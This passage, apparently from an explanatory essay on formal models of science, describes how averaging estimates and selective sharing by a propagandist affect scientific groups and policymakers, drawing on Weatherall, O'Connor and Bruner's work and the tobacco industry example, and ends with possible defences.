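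When scientists tested only the method they thought better, averaging their estimates made the group clearly less likely to find the better method. They all ended up with the same estimates, so they all tested the same method and could all drop the other at once. But if each scientist had a 0.5 per cent chance of testing the other method each round, averaging did no harm. In a group of ten, somebody then tests the less popular method about once every 20 rounds, so the group keeps getting evidence about it.

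Under a third rule, scientists waited before switching to a method that had begun to look better. With a wait of 10 rounds, averaging still did harm. With a wait of 50 rounds, groups of ten that averaged succeeded in 93.1 per cent of runs, compared with 95.7 per cent for those that didn't. So a group can agree about what is probably true without much harm, as long as its members don't all work on the same thing. The simulations covered only small groups in complete networks, but the explanation should apply more widely.

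### A propagandist who tells no lies

Even if scientists never stop testing, other people can settle on a false view if somebody filters the evidence. After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer, the American tobacco companies set up a research committee. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model this strategy by adding two kinds of people to Zollman's network:

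- Policymakers do no research but update on the results they receive. They start out sceptical of the better method, and each listens to some of the scientists.
- A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes on to the policymakers only those that favour the worse method.

In one of their settings, 20 scientists work in a cycle and test the new method on ten patients each per round, with a success rate of 55 per cent. Suppose all of them are using it. Each scientist then reports, on average, one more success than failure per round. But about 26 per cent of the reports contain more failures than successes, on average about three more. In a typical round, the propagandist therefore passes on about five reports, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes.

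A policymaker who listens to ten scientists hears a surplus of ten successes from them and 16 failures from the propagandist. With each round, the policymaker becomes more certain that the new method is worse, while the scientists become more certain that it is better. A policymaker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth.

The policymaker hears some of the unfavourable reports twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If the policymaker counted each report only once, listening to nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist had less influence but similar effects.

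All the reports are genuine, and the policymakers apply Bayes' theorem to each one. They go wrong because they treat the propagandist's selection as a random sample. If they knew that the propagandist had seen 20 reports and passed on all five unfavourable ones, they could infer that the other 15 did not favour the worse method.

### Why small studies help the propagandist

The propagandist depends on misleading results, which are more common in small studies. The table compares different ways of dividing the same 200 trials per round, again with a success rate of 55 per cent and a policymaker who listens to half the scientists.

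| Studies per round | Surplus of successes from the scientists | Surplus of failures from the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 200 studies with 1 patient | 10 | 90 |
| 20 studies with 10 patients | 10 | 16 |
| 2 studies with 100 patients | 10 | 1.6 |

If the propagandist also runs studies and publishes only those that favour the worse method, small studies again work best. A thousand studies with one patient each would yield about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish, while a single study with a thousand patients would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring the worse method. Weatherall and colleagues consider selective sharing more effective in many cases than producing such studies, because it costs less and carries less risk of exposure.

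Having more scientists doesn't necessarily protect the public from selective sharing. If policymakers listen to a fixed number of them, additional scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to share. Sparse communication may help scientists avoid a wrong consensus, but it also prolongs debate and gives the propagandist more time, which harms the public if the propagandist has more influence than the scientists.

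Journalists can cause similar problems without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give balanced coverage of controversial topics. In a variant of the model, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, because the favourable results are stronger on average. But they often move much more slowly than if the journalist reported every result or two picked at random.

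### Possible defences

Policymakers cannot easily ignore propagandists, because some are respected scientists. Weatherall and colleagues suggest listening to as many scientists as possible and watching for a few studies that come up again and again. Policymakers might also recognise a biased source by comparing its results with everyone else's, or give less weight to evidence that somebody may have filtered. Weatherall and colleagues leave open how well these last two methods would work, and note that some sensible-looking rules for distrusting sources can lead to lasting polarisation.

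Other defences concern how scientists work. Universities often reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and journals prefer positive results, which encourages many small studies. Weatherall and colleagues would give more credit for large studies, even if they find no effect, and would have funding bodies pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Or groups could combine their small studies before publishing, so that a propagandist cannot pick out single results. Combining studies seems better, because funding only a few large ones would leave fewer groups, making it less likely that somebody keeps testing an unpopular method.
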